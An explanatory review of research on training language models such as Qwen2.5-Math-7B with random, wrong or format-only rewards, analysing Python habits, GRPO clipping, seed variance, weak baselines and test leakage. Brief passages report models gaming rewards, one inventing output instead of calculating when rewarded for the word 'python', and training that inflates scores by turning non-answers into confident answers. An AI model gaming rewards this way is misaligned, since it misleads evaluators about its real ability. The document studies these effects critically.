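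When the researchers changed 999 to other numbers, the model still wrote code. When they reworded the problem to ask for a count of 999 objects to be written with the digits 0 to 5, the model solved it correctly in prose. They conclude that the model probably saw many solutions with code in pretraining and falls back on them when a question looks familiar. Lambert goes further in Interconnects and suspects that the pretraining data included the test questions with different numbers.

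The table compares responses with and without Python before any training. All figures are percentages on MATH-500.

| Model | Responses with Python | Correct with Python | Correct in prose | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 |
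| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 | – | 9.0 | 9.0 |

OLMo-2-7B-SFT is OLMo-2-7B after further training on example responses. The paper reports Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prose accuracy as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.

Python use was associated with correct answers in the two Qwen2.5-Math models and with wrong answers in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The evidence for the second pair is thin because these models rarely wrote prose. The 40.0% for OLMo-2-7B-SFT is four correct out of ten prose answers, and the 61.5% for Qwen2.5-7B is 24 out of 39. These models may also have used prose mostly on easier questions.

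### How much of the gain came from switching to Python

During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python more often under every reward. With most rewards, Python appeared in about 90% of responses within 15 steps. With the coin toss, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Accuracy rose at the same time.

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used Python or prose on each, before training and after 150 steps. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages. The net gain is the number of questions that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong.

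| Reward | Responses with Python | Correct with Python | Correct in prose | Net gain (questions) | Net gain on questions switched from prose to Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 61% | 28% | – | – |
| True answers | 47% | 74% | 82% | 144 | 36 (25%) |
| Majority vote | 72% | 74% | 83% | 135 | 68 (50%) |
| Wrong answers | 86% | 72% | 83% | 121 | 71 (59%) |
| Format only | 93% | 71% | 76% | 110 | 83 (75%) |
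| Coin toss | 82% | 62% | 80% | 78 | 64 (82%) |

Shao and colleagues report that, averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from prose to Python. The share ranged from a quarter when the reward was based on true answers to four fifths when it was based on a coin toss. The less information the reward carried about correct answers, the larger the share.

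In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the switch to Python accounted for 78.7% of the average gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, where using Python correlated with wrong answers, 93.9% of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from Python to prose.

When rewarded for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used Python sharply more at first, but by step 150 its use had fallen below the starting level. Over the same period the model's prose became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning from the correct rewards, not just using an old habit more often.

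The counts support only part of this interpretation. Prose accuracy rose from 28% to between 76% and 83% under every reward, including 80% with the coin toss. Some of this rise could come from selection, if the trained models used prose only on questions that suit it. The model trained with true answers used prose on 263 questions and still got 82% of them right, while the coin-toss model used it on only 90.

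The large rise in prose accuracy also suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not bad at reasoning in prose to begin with. Many of its early prose responses probably failed for some other reason, possibly repetition, that almost any training could remove. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, and that this seldom happens in responses with code.

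One experiment gave every response a reward of 1 unless it repeated some string more than ten times. This raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but had little effect on the other models or harmed them. Rewarding the word "python" may therefore work partly because responses that contain it are less likely to get stuck repeating themselves, in addition to any help from the code itself.

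### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding Python

Accuracy and Python use rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other, so Shao and colleagues changed Python use directly in three ways.

The simplest method was to make every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 36.2% to 60.4%. The 7B model's gain was 70% of what it gained from 300 steps of training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered the scores of most other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 36.8% to 15.2%) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 41.6% to 22.2%).

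The result for Qwen2.5-7B is hard to explain by how often it writes code. It already wrote Python in 92% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, so writing Python every time should have left it near 40%. The forced opening must have made its responses with code less accurate, perhaps because it made the model start a program before it had reasoned about the problem. The prompt therefore changes more than how often a model uses code, and other effects may also contribute to the 15-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

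The second intervention gave a reward of 1 to any response containing the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the prompt, while other models improved little. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding the same word destroyed a model's ability to do long sums, because the model invented output instead of calculating.

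Rewarding the word could help here because, before training, 80% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct responses to MATH-500 contained Python, compared with 50% of its wrong ones. This gives the reward a signal factor J of about 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the same as a true answer key with 35% of the rewards flipped. For Qwen2.5-7B, J is −0.06. These values may differ on the training questions, and J shrinks toward zero once nearly every response contains the word.

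In the third intervention, a response had to satisfy the original reward and also avoid the word "python". The effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

- With the format-only reward, the gain disappeared.
- With the reward for wrong answers, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, but the gains on AMC and AIME were smaller.
- With true answers, the model still improved.

Code reasoning thus seems necessary for the gain from the format-only reward, but not for the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had expected the ban to reduce both gains. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers also encourages other useful habits in the model, such as repeating itself less.

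They did not report results for the coin-toss reward combined with the ban on code, although the coin toss was the reward whose gain depended most on the switch to Python. That test would be hard to interpret because the combined reward would no longer be random. Responses with code would never be rewarded, while responses in prose would be rewarded half the time.

The ban helped models that were poor at code reasoning. OLMo-2-7B-SFT got worse with the format-only and wrong-answer rewards alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when the ban was added. So a reward that doesn't check correctness can help a model outside the Qwen family if it discourages one of that model's bad habits.

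### Why a reward for wrong answers can help

The negative J for this reward predicts that the model will get worse, but J only compares correct responses with wrong ones. It doesn't measure differences among wrong responses, and an untrained model produces many kinds of these, including some that never reach an answer.

Shao and colleagues think wrong keys help because many are close to the correct answer, so a response that reaches one has usually reasoned mostly correctly. Rollout B, for example, gets only one digit wrong. They also think a wrong key works as a format check.

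According to their slides, a few keys were variants of the correct answer that the checker had failed to recognise. Zhu and Kang later audited the keys and found that about one in six were such variants.

The evidence does not clearly favour one of these explanations. After Zhu and Kang removed the keys that were correct, the format-only reward did at least as well as the wrong keys, which suggests that the format check is enough to explain the gain. But in the original runs, the wrong-answer reward ended 10 points ahead of the format-only reward and still worked on MATH-500 when Python was forbidden. The correct keys mixed in with the wrong ones could account for that advantage. Repeating the Python ban with the filtered keys would test this.

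An inverted reward gives a 1 to every wrong response and a 0 to every correct one, so a response that never finishes gets the same reward as a near miss. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares this reward with the coin toss and the wrong-answer reward. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training collapsed under the inverted reward and gave unstable results under the other two, while training with true answers gave steady gains.

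## What moves the model when the reward carries no information?

Coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that the model improved because many of the rewarded responses were correct. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so it pushes against unrewarded responses as hard as it pushes toward rewarded ones, and just as many of the unrewarded responses are correct.

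Every rollout in a group has the same chance of a reward, whatever it contains, so its advantage averages zero. If 8 of 16 rollouts get a reward, those 8 have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, but another random draw could just as easily have reversed the signs. An unbiased method's average update follows the true effect on the reward, so here it should be zero.

The model will still move in a single run, because each step pushes it in a random direction and the pushes only partly cancel. After 100 equal steps, a random walk typically ends about ten step lengths from where it started.

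Equal and opposite changes to a token's score can also change its probability on average. A network computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.90 and competes with one alternative. Raising its score by 1 gives a probability of 0.96, and lowering it by 1 gives 0.77. The average of the two is 0.86, so random changes make the model less certain of this token on average. Test scores may therefore change on average even when the random changes average to zero.

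### A coin toss in the clipped objective

PPO and GRPO make several updates with each batch of rollouts. In the runs of Shao and colleagues, each step produced 1,024 responses and made eight updates, each from 128 of them. After the first update, the model is no longer exactly the one that wrote the responses. The algorithms track the difference with a ratio R for each token, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For a token with advantage A, they maximise

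L = min( R · A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function leaves R unchanged inside the range and replaces it with the nearest limit outside. These experiments use ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. When R is outside the range and the clipped term is the smaller one, L no longer depends on R, so the token has no effect on the update.

The table shows what happens to a token that is equally likely to have an advantage of +1 or −1.

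| Ratio R | L and push if A = +1 | L and push if A = −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (below the range) | 0.7, up | −0.8, none | Up, half strength |
| 1.0 (inside the range) | 1.0, up | −1.0, down | None |
| 1.3 (above the range) | 1.2, none | −1.3, down | Down, half strength |

While a token's probability stays within 20% of its value at the start of the step, the two pushes cancel on average. Beyond that, clipping removes the push that would move the probability further away, and the remaining push moves it back, so clipping resists large changes. In PPO, a critic that has learned to predict 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, so the remaining push has the same direction and half the strength.

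### Does clipping strengthen existing habits?

Shao and colleagues derive the same leftover push and argue that it favours tokens the model already prefers. Their example is a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so a small rise triggers a downward push. They argue that over many steps this strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of writing Python, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Llama models have no such habit, and OLMo-2-7B-SFT has a harmful one.

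The derivation explains why a model's habits would persist within a step, but not why they would grow stronger. In the example, the upward push on the likely token begins only after its probability has dropped below 0.68, so it can undo a loss but can't lift the token above 0.85. If the token does rise from 0.85 to 0.90, the combined probability of the other tokens falls from 0.15 to 0.10, a ratio of 0.67, and clipping then pushes them back up.

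When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards with clipping, the average probability it gave to its own tokens rose, and so did its use of Python. Without clipping, the average probability stayed about the same.

Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways:

- They removed the clip function from the objective and kept the eight updates per step.
- They used all 1,024 responses for a single update, so that R was always 1.
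- They sampled rollouts for only 8 questions per step instead of 64, which also left a single update.

In runs of up to 650 steps, the model with clipping gained about 21 points, while none of the three alternatives gave a reliable gain. Shao and colleagues then repeated all four set-ups with several random seeds, which determine a run's random choices. The model improved consistently with clipping, but without it the average score did not improve. When they removed the clip function, scores varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy, while scores stayed within a narrow band in the runs with one update per step.

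Removing the clip function tests the effect of clipping more fairly than making one update per step, because it keeps the number of updates the same. Some of the runs without the clip function did improve. A run with one update per step makes 650 updates in 650 steps, as many as the standard run makes in 81 steps. The standard run needed 150 steps to gain 15.6 points, so the scores of the runs with one update per step may have stayed flat because they made too few updates.

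The model's gain with a reward probability of 0.001 is also hard to explain by clipping alone. Each step has about one reward, so in about three steps out of four, at most one of the eight updates uses a reward. Before that update, only momentum from earlier steps can have moved the model, so R is close to 1 and there is little to clip.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues called the clipping explanation a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present it as a result, writing that they "show that GRPO exhibits a clipping bias".

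### Algorithms that stay put

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, a 2025 online post. The true gradient is zero under a random reward, so an algorithm that systematically changes the model's performance is not following that gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes.

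RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the average reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. If two of four rollouts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the first two have an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the other two have 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. RLOO doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation. REBEL compares pairs of responses and adjusts the model until the difference in how much their probabilities have changed matches the difference in their rewards. The other two algorithms were PPO and GRPO.

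RLOO and REBEL left the model's performance unchanged with random rewards and improved it only when the rewards were correct. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably. GRPO, for example, raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another.

They also tried a two-armed bandit without a language model, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, here equally good on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, favored neither option. GRPO drifted toward whichever option the agent was more likely to choose at the start, as Shao and colleagues would predict.

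Oertell and colleagues attribute the model's movement to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. When the rewards are independent coin tosses, normalisation can't favour any rollout on average, since all of them have the same chance of a reward. That leaves clipping as the source of any systematic bias in the language-model runs. But an unbiased random walk could also rise with one seed and fall with another, so these two runs show that the movements are large without showing a bias.

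Their set-up also differed from that of Shao and colleagues. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, it used a learning rate one fifth as large, half the batch size, different training questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. A smaller learning rate shortens a random walk, which may help explain why RLOO and REBEL stayed flat.

### How large is the clipping effect?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* appeared in December 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. It gives a mathematical bound on the effect of clipping and reports repeated runs with random rewards.

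The proof splits the training objective into an unclipped part and a correction from the upper clipping limit. The size of the correction depends on how often tokens hit that limit. In training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 0.1% of tokens did, and never more than 0.2%. With these figures, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, groups of 16 and responses of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. The paper concludes that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

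The size comparison does not show that clipping is unimportant. When the rewards are random, the unclipped part is mostly noise whose direction changes from group to group, so a much smaller push can matter more if its direction stays the same. Suppose each update has a constant drift of 1 unit and noise of 17 units. After 2,400 updates (300 steps of eight), the noise has moved the model by about 17 × √2,400 = 833 units and the drift by 2,400. A clipping push won't keep the same direction for 2,400 updates, so this example doesn't prove that clipping matters. The proof also treats an update as a direct change to token probabilities, whereas a real update changes parameters that all tokens share.

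The experiments are a more serious challenge. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with clipping and several times without it, using random rewards and the same training questions as Shao and colleagues. The MATH-500 score sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it, which is nearly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

The team attributes the conflict to Shao and colleagues leaving out the instruction to put the final answer in a box, to which Qwen2.5-Math is sensitive. But Shao and colleagues say they used the model's default prompt, which contains that instruction. So the disagreement is still unexplained, and chance differences between runs are a plausible part of it.

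### Entropy and model strength

Across the same runs, entropy (the variety of the model's choices) fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The rise fits the earlier example of the token at 0.90, where random pushes made the model less certain.

The paper proves a version of this for a single unclipped step. When a model chooses between two options, random rewards lower its entropy on average, making it more certain, if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82. They raise its entropy on average if the probability is higher.

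Lower entropy did not reliably mean better performance. Scores improved in some runs while entropy rose, and a run in another experiment settled into low entropy with poor accuracy. The outcome also depended on the training questions. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems instead of easier ones, its score fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without improving much. Two stronger models did improve early in training on the AIME problems: QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

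From this the team concludes that random rewards help strong models, where strength means accuracy on the training questions. Their explanation uses a quantity they call damage, the part of the push toward correct rollouts that a correct checker would provide and a coin toss does not. For a group of G rollouts of which n are correct, it averages

damage = n · (G − n) / G

With 16 rollouts, the damage falls from 4 when 8 are correct to 3 when 12 are correct and 0.94 when 15 are correct, so stronger models lose less.

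However, the formula gives the same values for weak models. The damage is also 3 when only 4 rollouts are correct and 0.94 when only one is. Under a coin toss, the average push toward correct rollouts is zero for any n, so the damage equals the whole signal that a correct checker would have given, which is small when there was little to learn. This may explain why a strong model loses little by training on random rewards, but not why its score would rise.

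The variance of the damage is n(G − n)/(4G), where n of the G rollouts are correct. With 16 rollouts, it is 1 when half are correct and 0.23 when 15 are. Random rewards therefore push a model strongly toward or away from correct answers when it gets about half of them right, and weakly when it gets nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. A run that happens to reach high accuracy would tend to stay there. Shao and colleagues observed this in their runs with random rewards, where accuracy moved randomly for a period, then rose and stayed high.

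The evidence that stronger models gain more from random rewards is mixed. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve comparably, which supports the claim. The Llama result also shows that the effect is not specific to Qwen, and it counts against the view in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that leaked test questions fully explain the gains. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150, when its updates became extremely large. Clipping prevents such collapses, as it was designed to do. However, the model in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* started at 72.2% and gained almost nothing from random rewards.

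### Two models, the same random rewards

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (autumn 2026) tests whether the quality of the responses explains which models benefit. Its main experiment uses two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses to arithmetic problems. Each then trained on each set, with the same random rewards attached to the same responses, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The table gives accuracy on new problems in percent, and the average gain in points.

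| Copy that wrote the responses | Copy that trained on them | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

In each pair, both copies had the same number of wrong responses rewarded by chance, but the later copy still gained more. So the rollouts alone do not determine the outcome, and the damage explanation is incomplete.

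The comparison is weaker for the earlier copy's responses than for the later copy's, because one run produced most of the gain. The best run with the earlier copy's responses gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5-point average gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. With the later copy's responses, the 15 runs other than the best still gained about 12 points on average.

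In a second experiment, the team replaced every mathematics question in the training input with random tokens. They used a copy of OLMo-2-7B saved later in mid-training, with an accuracy of 20.5%. One condition kept the surrounding instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. Each condition had 32 runs with random rewards.

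The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every measurement in every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The model saw no real problems and got no information about right answers, so it can't have learned arithmetic from this training. The instruction probably led it to write something like a solution, and the random updates then changed how it writes solutions. When the prompt contained only random tokens, the updates acted on text that had little to do with the test. A simple change, such as putting the answer on the marked line more often, could account for much of the gain. The team did not identify the change but says the model may merely have learned to give its correct responses more reliably.

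### Reachability

The paper treats the response to random rewards as a measurement of the model. It defines reachability as the highest average score that a model can reach from its current state, given a training budget and a set of allowed training procedures:

Reach(θ) = max over allowed procedures of E[ score after training from θ ]

θ is the model's current parameters, and E is the average over the random choices in training. If no allowed procedure uses correct answers, any gain must come from the model and its input. The average gain with random rewards is then a lower bound on what training without correct answers can achieve.

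Models with equal scores can differ greatly in reachability. Two copies of OLMo-2-7B both started at 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

Random rewards produced an average gain of 0.5 points early in pretraining, 4.3 at its end and 26.8 shortly after mid-training began. Correct rewards already produced a gain of 79.5 points at the end of pretraining. The 26.8-point gain came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5% accuracy. This split is consistent with runs wandering and then staying where accuracy is high.

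Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain per checkpoint with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. If these gains reflected an ability the model had developed by then, they should not disappear between neighbouring checkpoints.

The definition of reachability uses averages, but the paper's most striking results come from the best of many runs, and no one could identify those runs without an answer key. Reachability also describes how far a model can improve, but it doesn't explain which of its behaviors changed.

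### Which predictions held?

The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Different seeds | Model families | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens habits (Shao and colleagues) | Most runs move the same way | Gains where the habit goes with correct answers | No systematic gain |
| Biased algorithms (Oertell and colleagues) | Large moves in either direction with PPO and GRPO | No specific prediction | Flat scores if nothing else biases the update |
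| Model strength (*Exploration vs Exploitation*) | Smoother curves for accurate models | Gains in any family if the model is strong enough | Gains remain possible |
| Starting model and input (*Probe with Participation Trophies*) | Wide spread | Large gains only once mid-training has begun, in any family | No specific prediction |

The prediction that results would vary widely between seeds held up best. Scores under GRPO both rose and fell in the runs of Oertell and colleagues, clipped runs sometimes declined in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and the whole gain on one OLMo-2 copy came from half the runs. Shao and colleagues found more consistent gains with clipping. Scores rose in all four of their runs with different reward probabilities, which would happen one time in sixteen if rises and falls were equally likely.

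Shao and colleagues were right that many models gain nothing from random rewards. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B and some OLMo-2 copies did gain, which shows that a model doesn't have to use Python to benefit. It doesn't have to start out strong either, since the OLMo-2 copy that gained 26.8 points started at 13.5%.

The results on clipping conflict. Shao and colleagues saw no average gain without clipping, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports frequent gains without it. RLOO, which does not clip, stayed flat. When a coin toss sets the reward, RLOO and unclipped GRPO differ mainly in the size of their advantages, so one would expect them to behave alike. The larger learning rate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* may explain its gains.

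A combination of noise and easily changed habits fits these results better than clipping alone. Random updates change the model in every run, and if an easily changed habit is holding down its score, the score has a good chance of rising. Clipping affects how far and how steadily the model changes. No one has tested this explanation directly. It could be tested by training the same model with many seeds at several learning rates, with and without clipping, and reporting the full distribution of scores.

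### What a single seed cannot answer

One run with random rewards can show that a large gain is possible without any information about correct answers, but not whether random rewards raise the score on average, because a lucky run looks the same as a systematic effect. Comparing one clipped run with one unclipped run can't show whether clipping matters either, since two runs with identical settings may differ by more than the effect of clipping.

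The same problem affects claims that a model does not benefit. If half of all runs on a model improve, as with the OLMo-2 copy from shortly after the start of mid-training, there is a 50% chance that a single run shows no improvement, but only about a 3% chance that none of five runs does. Shao and colleagues' comparison of ten models appears to show one run for each model and reward, so some of the models that seemed not to benefit from the coin toss might have improved with another seed.

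## How much of the gain comes from a badly measured start or a leaked test?

Every gain in these experiments is the trained model's test score minus the untrained model's. If a poor measurement understates the untrained model's score, the gain looks too large, however many seeds researchers run. The gain also misleads if the model saw the test questions in pretraining, because the later training may only help it recall memorized answers. Critics have raised both objections, mostly about Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

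### What the untrained model scores with other prompts

In an online post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for its untrained model with scores for the same model from Alibaba or from a separate project that re-measured models under one standard set-up. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than these outside scores, and in several cases even the trained model scored below the outside score for the untrained one.

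For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues had measured 49.4% on MATH-500, and the standard set-up gave 64.3%. Two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, give 64.8% and 63.6%. Chandak and colleagues list several possible causes of low starting scores:

- The prompt asks for the answer in an unsuitable form.
- The program that extracts the answers misses some correct ones.
- The sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, differs from the recommended value.
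- The limit on response length is too low.
- The prompt contains no worked examples.

Some of Alibaba's scores use few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt. The trained models' scores may not, so Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair. They argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should still beat a few examples, which require no training.

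The low starting scores were not specific to random rewards. The paper on training with a single example reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, Chandak and colleagues attribute part of this rise to an unsuitable temperature. Shao and colleagues raised the same model's score from 36.2% to 60.4% just by starting its responses with a sentence about Python, so about two thirds of the rise was available without training.

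A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Alibaba's paper reports only 55.4% for the base model, even with four worked examples, which makes a starting score of 49% believable. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test, not MATH-500. The reader also said that a better measurement might add 15 points to the trained model's score as well, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should be measured the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models.

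A better prompt seems unlikely to add a flat 15 points, at least for the model trained on true answers. That would raise its score from 78.5% to over 93%, while the reader put Alibaba's instruction-tuned version at a little over 80%. A model trained for 300 steps with one prompt has also had a chance to adapt to it, so a better prompt should help it less. The reader's proposed test is now possible because Shao and colleagues have released trained models.

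### A prompt made of filler text

In a follow-up post to Spurious Rewards, Shao and colleagues reported an even more favourable prompt, which put the test question into placeholder text from LaTeX, a typesetting system. Such text, usually mock Latin, fills a page until the real text is written. With this prompt, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 68.8% on MATH-500, 19.4 points higher than with Alibaba's default prompt. The placeholder text also beat every established prompt they tried.

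The table measures the gains of Shao and colleagues' trained models against the three starting scores, in percentage points.

| Reward | Score after 300 steps | Gain over 49.4% (default prompt) | Gain over 64.3% (standard set-up) | Gain over 68.8% (filler text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
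| Coin toss | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Format only | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

The last two columns compare an untrained model on a good prompt with a trained model on the default prompt, so they probably understate the gains a little. The 68.8% may also overstate the untrained model's ability, because the best of many prompts tried on the same 500 questions will do well partly by luck.

Even so, the gain from coin-toss rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to between 2.0 and 6.5, and the gain from the format-only reward disappears. Adding a sentence of meaningless text to the prompt improved the model's results nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Since that text contains no mathematics either, this supports the view that random rewards mostly change how the model responds to its prompt.

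The team comes closest to answering this objection when they report that their results hold across several prompts. They also note that prompt sensitivity makes absolute scores from different papers hard to compare. The consistency across prompts answers the charge that the whole effect comes from one unlucky prompt, but the size of the 21.4-point gain still depends on the particular starting score it was measured from.

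True-answer rewards beat coin-toss rewards by 7.7 points whichever starting score is used, because both models began from the same parameters and took the same test with the same prompt. That difference is about half of the 14.2-point gain over the standard set-up, but only a quarter of the original 29.1-point gain, so the better baseline makes the true answers look more important.

### Why the default prompt scored so low

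*Reasoning or Memorization?* identifies the chat template as a reason for the low starting scores. The template is a fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in this format, but base models have not had this training. The team tested Qwen and Llama models on MATH-500 with and without the template, both by choosing the most probable token at each step and by drawing 16 random samples. The template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

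The untrained models scored best with no template and always choosing the most probable token. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from training came from learning to cope with the template, which brought its score close to what it had already reached without the template. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already knew the template, gained very little from the same training.

### A start at 5%

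The Qwen2.5-7B that Lv and colleagues trained on flipped rewards and reasoning phrases started even lower, at 4.82% on MATH-500 according to Gupta and Joshi. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for a model of the same name. Alibaba adds "Instruct" to the names of its instruction-tuned versions, so this name refers to the base model. If both scores are for that model, the difference of almost 37 points must come from the prompt, the sampling settings or the way the checker finds the answer.

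Shao and colleagues used no extra instructions for this model. In their reward-model experiments, Lv and colleagues separate the model's thinking from its final response, so that prompt presumably asked for a set layout. If their mathematics prompt did too, a base model that had never practised the layout would often fail to follow it, and the checker would find no answer. A base model may also solve a problem and then continue with a new question of its own, so a checker that reads the last answer can mark the wrong one. Neither explanation has been tested, but Qwen2.5-7B's score clearly depends on the prompt. In Shao and colleagues' test, the opening sentence about Python cut it from 41.6% to 22.2%.

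The 41.6% allows a rough estimate of how much of the rise was learning to answer in the expected form.

| Lv and colleagues' run | Peak | Rise from 4.82% | Rise up to 41.6% | Rise beyond 41.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards | 75.85% | 71.0 | 36.8 (52%) | 34.3 |
| 40% of rewards flipped | 72.02% | 67.2 | 36.8 (55%) | 30.4 |
| Phrases only | 70.21% | 65.4 | 36.8 (56%) | 28.6 |

On this estimate, slightly more than half of each rise may have been due to form. The share would be larger if 41.6% is too low, as the results on chat templates suggest it could be, and smaller if Lv and colleagues' model was worse at the start for some reason other than form.

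*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a related problem called attempt inflation, in which training can turn responses without an answer into confident answers. This raises the score even if the model's mathematics has not improved. The paper also warns against comparing trained and untrained models on different budgets, such as different numbers of attempts or tokens.

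If much of the gain was easy to get, that would explain why the 7B model learned so fast with a fifth of the reward signal. It would also make the 67-point rise weaker evidence that noisy rewards teach a lot of mathematics. The comparisons between flip rates remain valid because every run had the same start and scoring. In tests on programming problems, where a prompt for boxed answers plays no role, moderate random flips also did limited damage.

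### Questions with the ending cut off

The second objection is that models may have already seen the test. MATH-500 and its solutions are on the web, and developers pretrain on very large collections of web pages. A model that has seen a question often enough should be able to complete it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for this by giving a model the first part of each question and letting it continue.

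One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same words into a different question, about divisors.

The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

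| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama completes a few questions because some endings are easy to guess. Guessing cannot be the main reason for Qwen's results, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions but none of those in the two newest tests. It still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 40% of each, and it is unlikely to have reproduced whole sentences word for word by chance.

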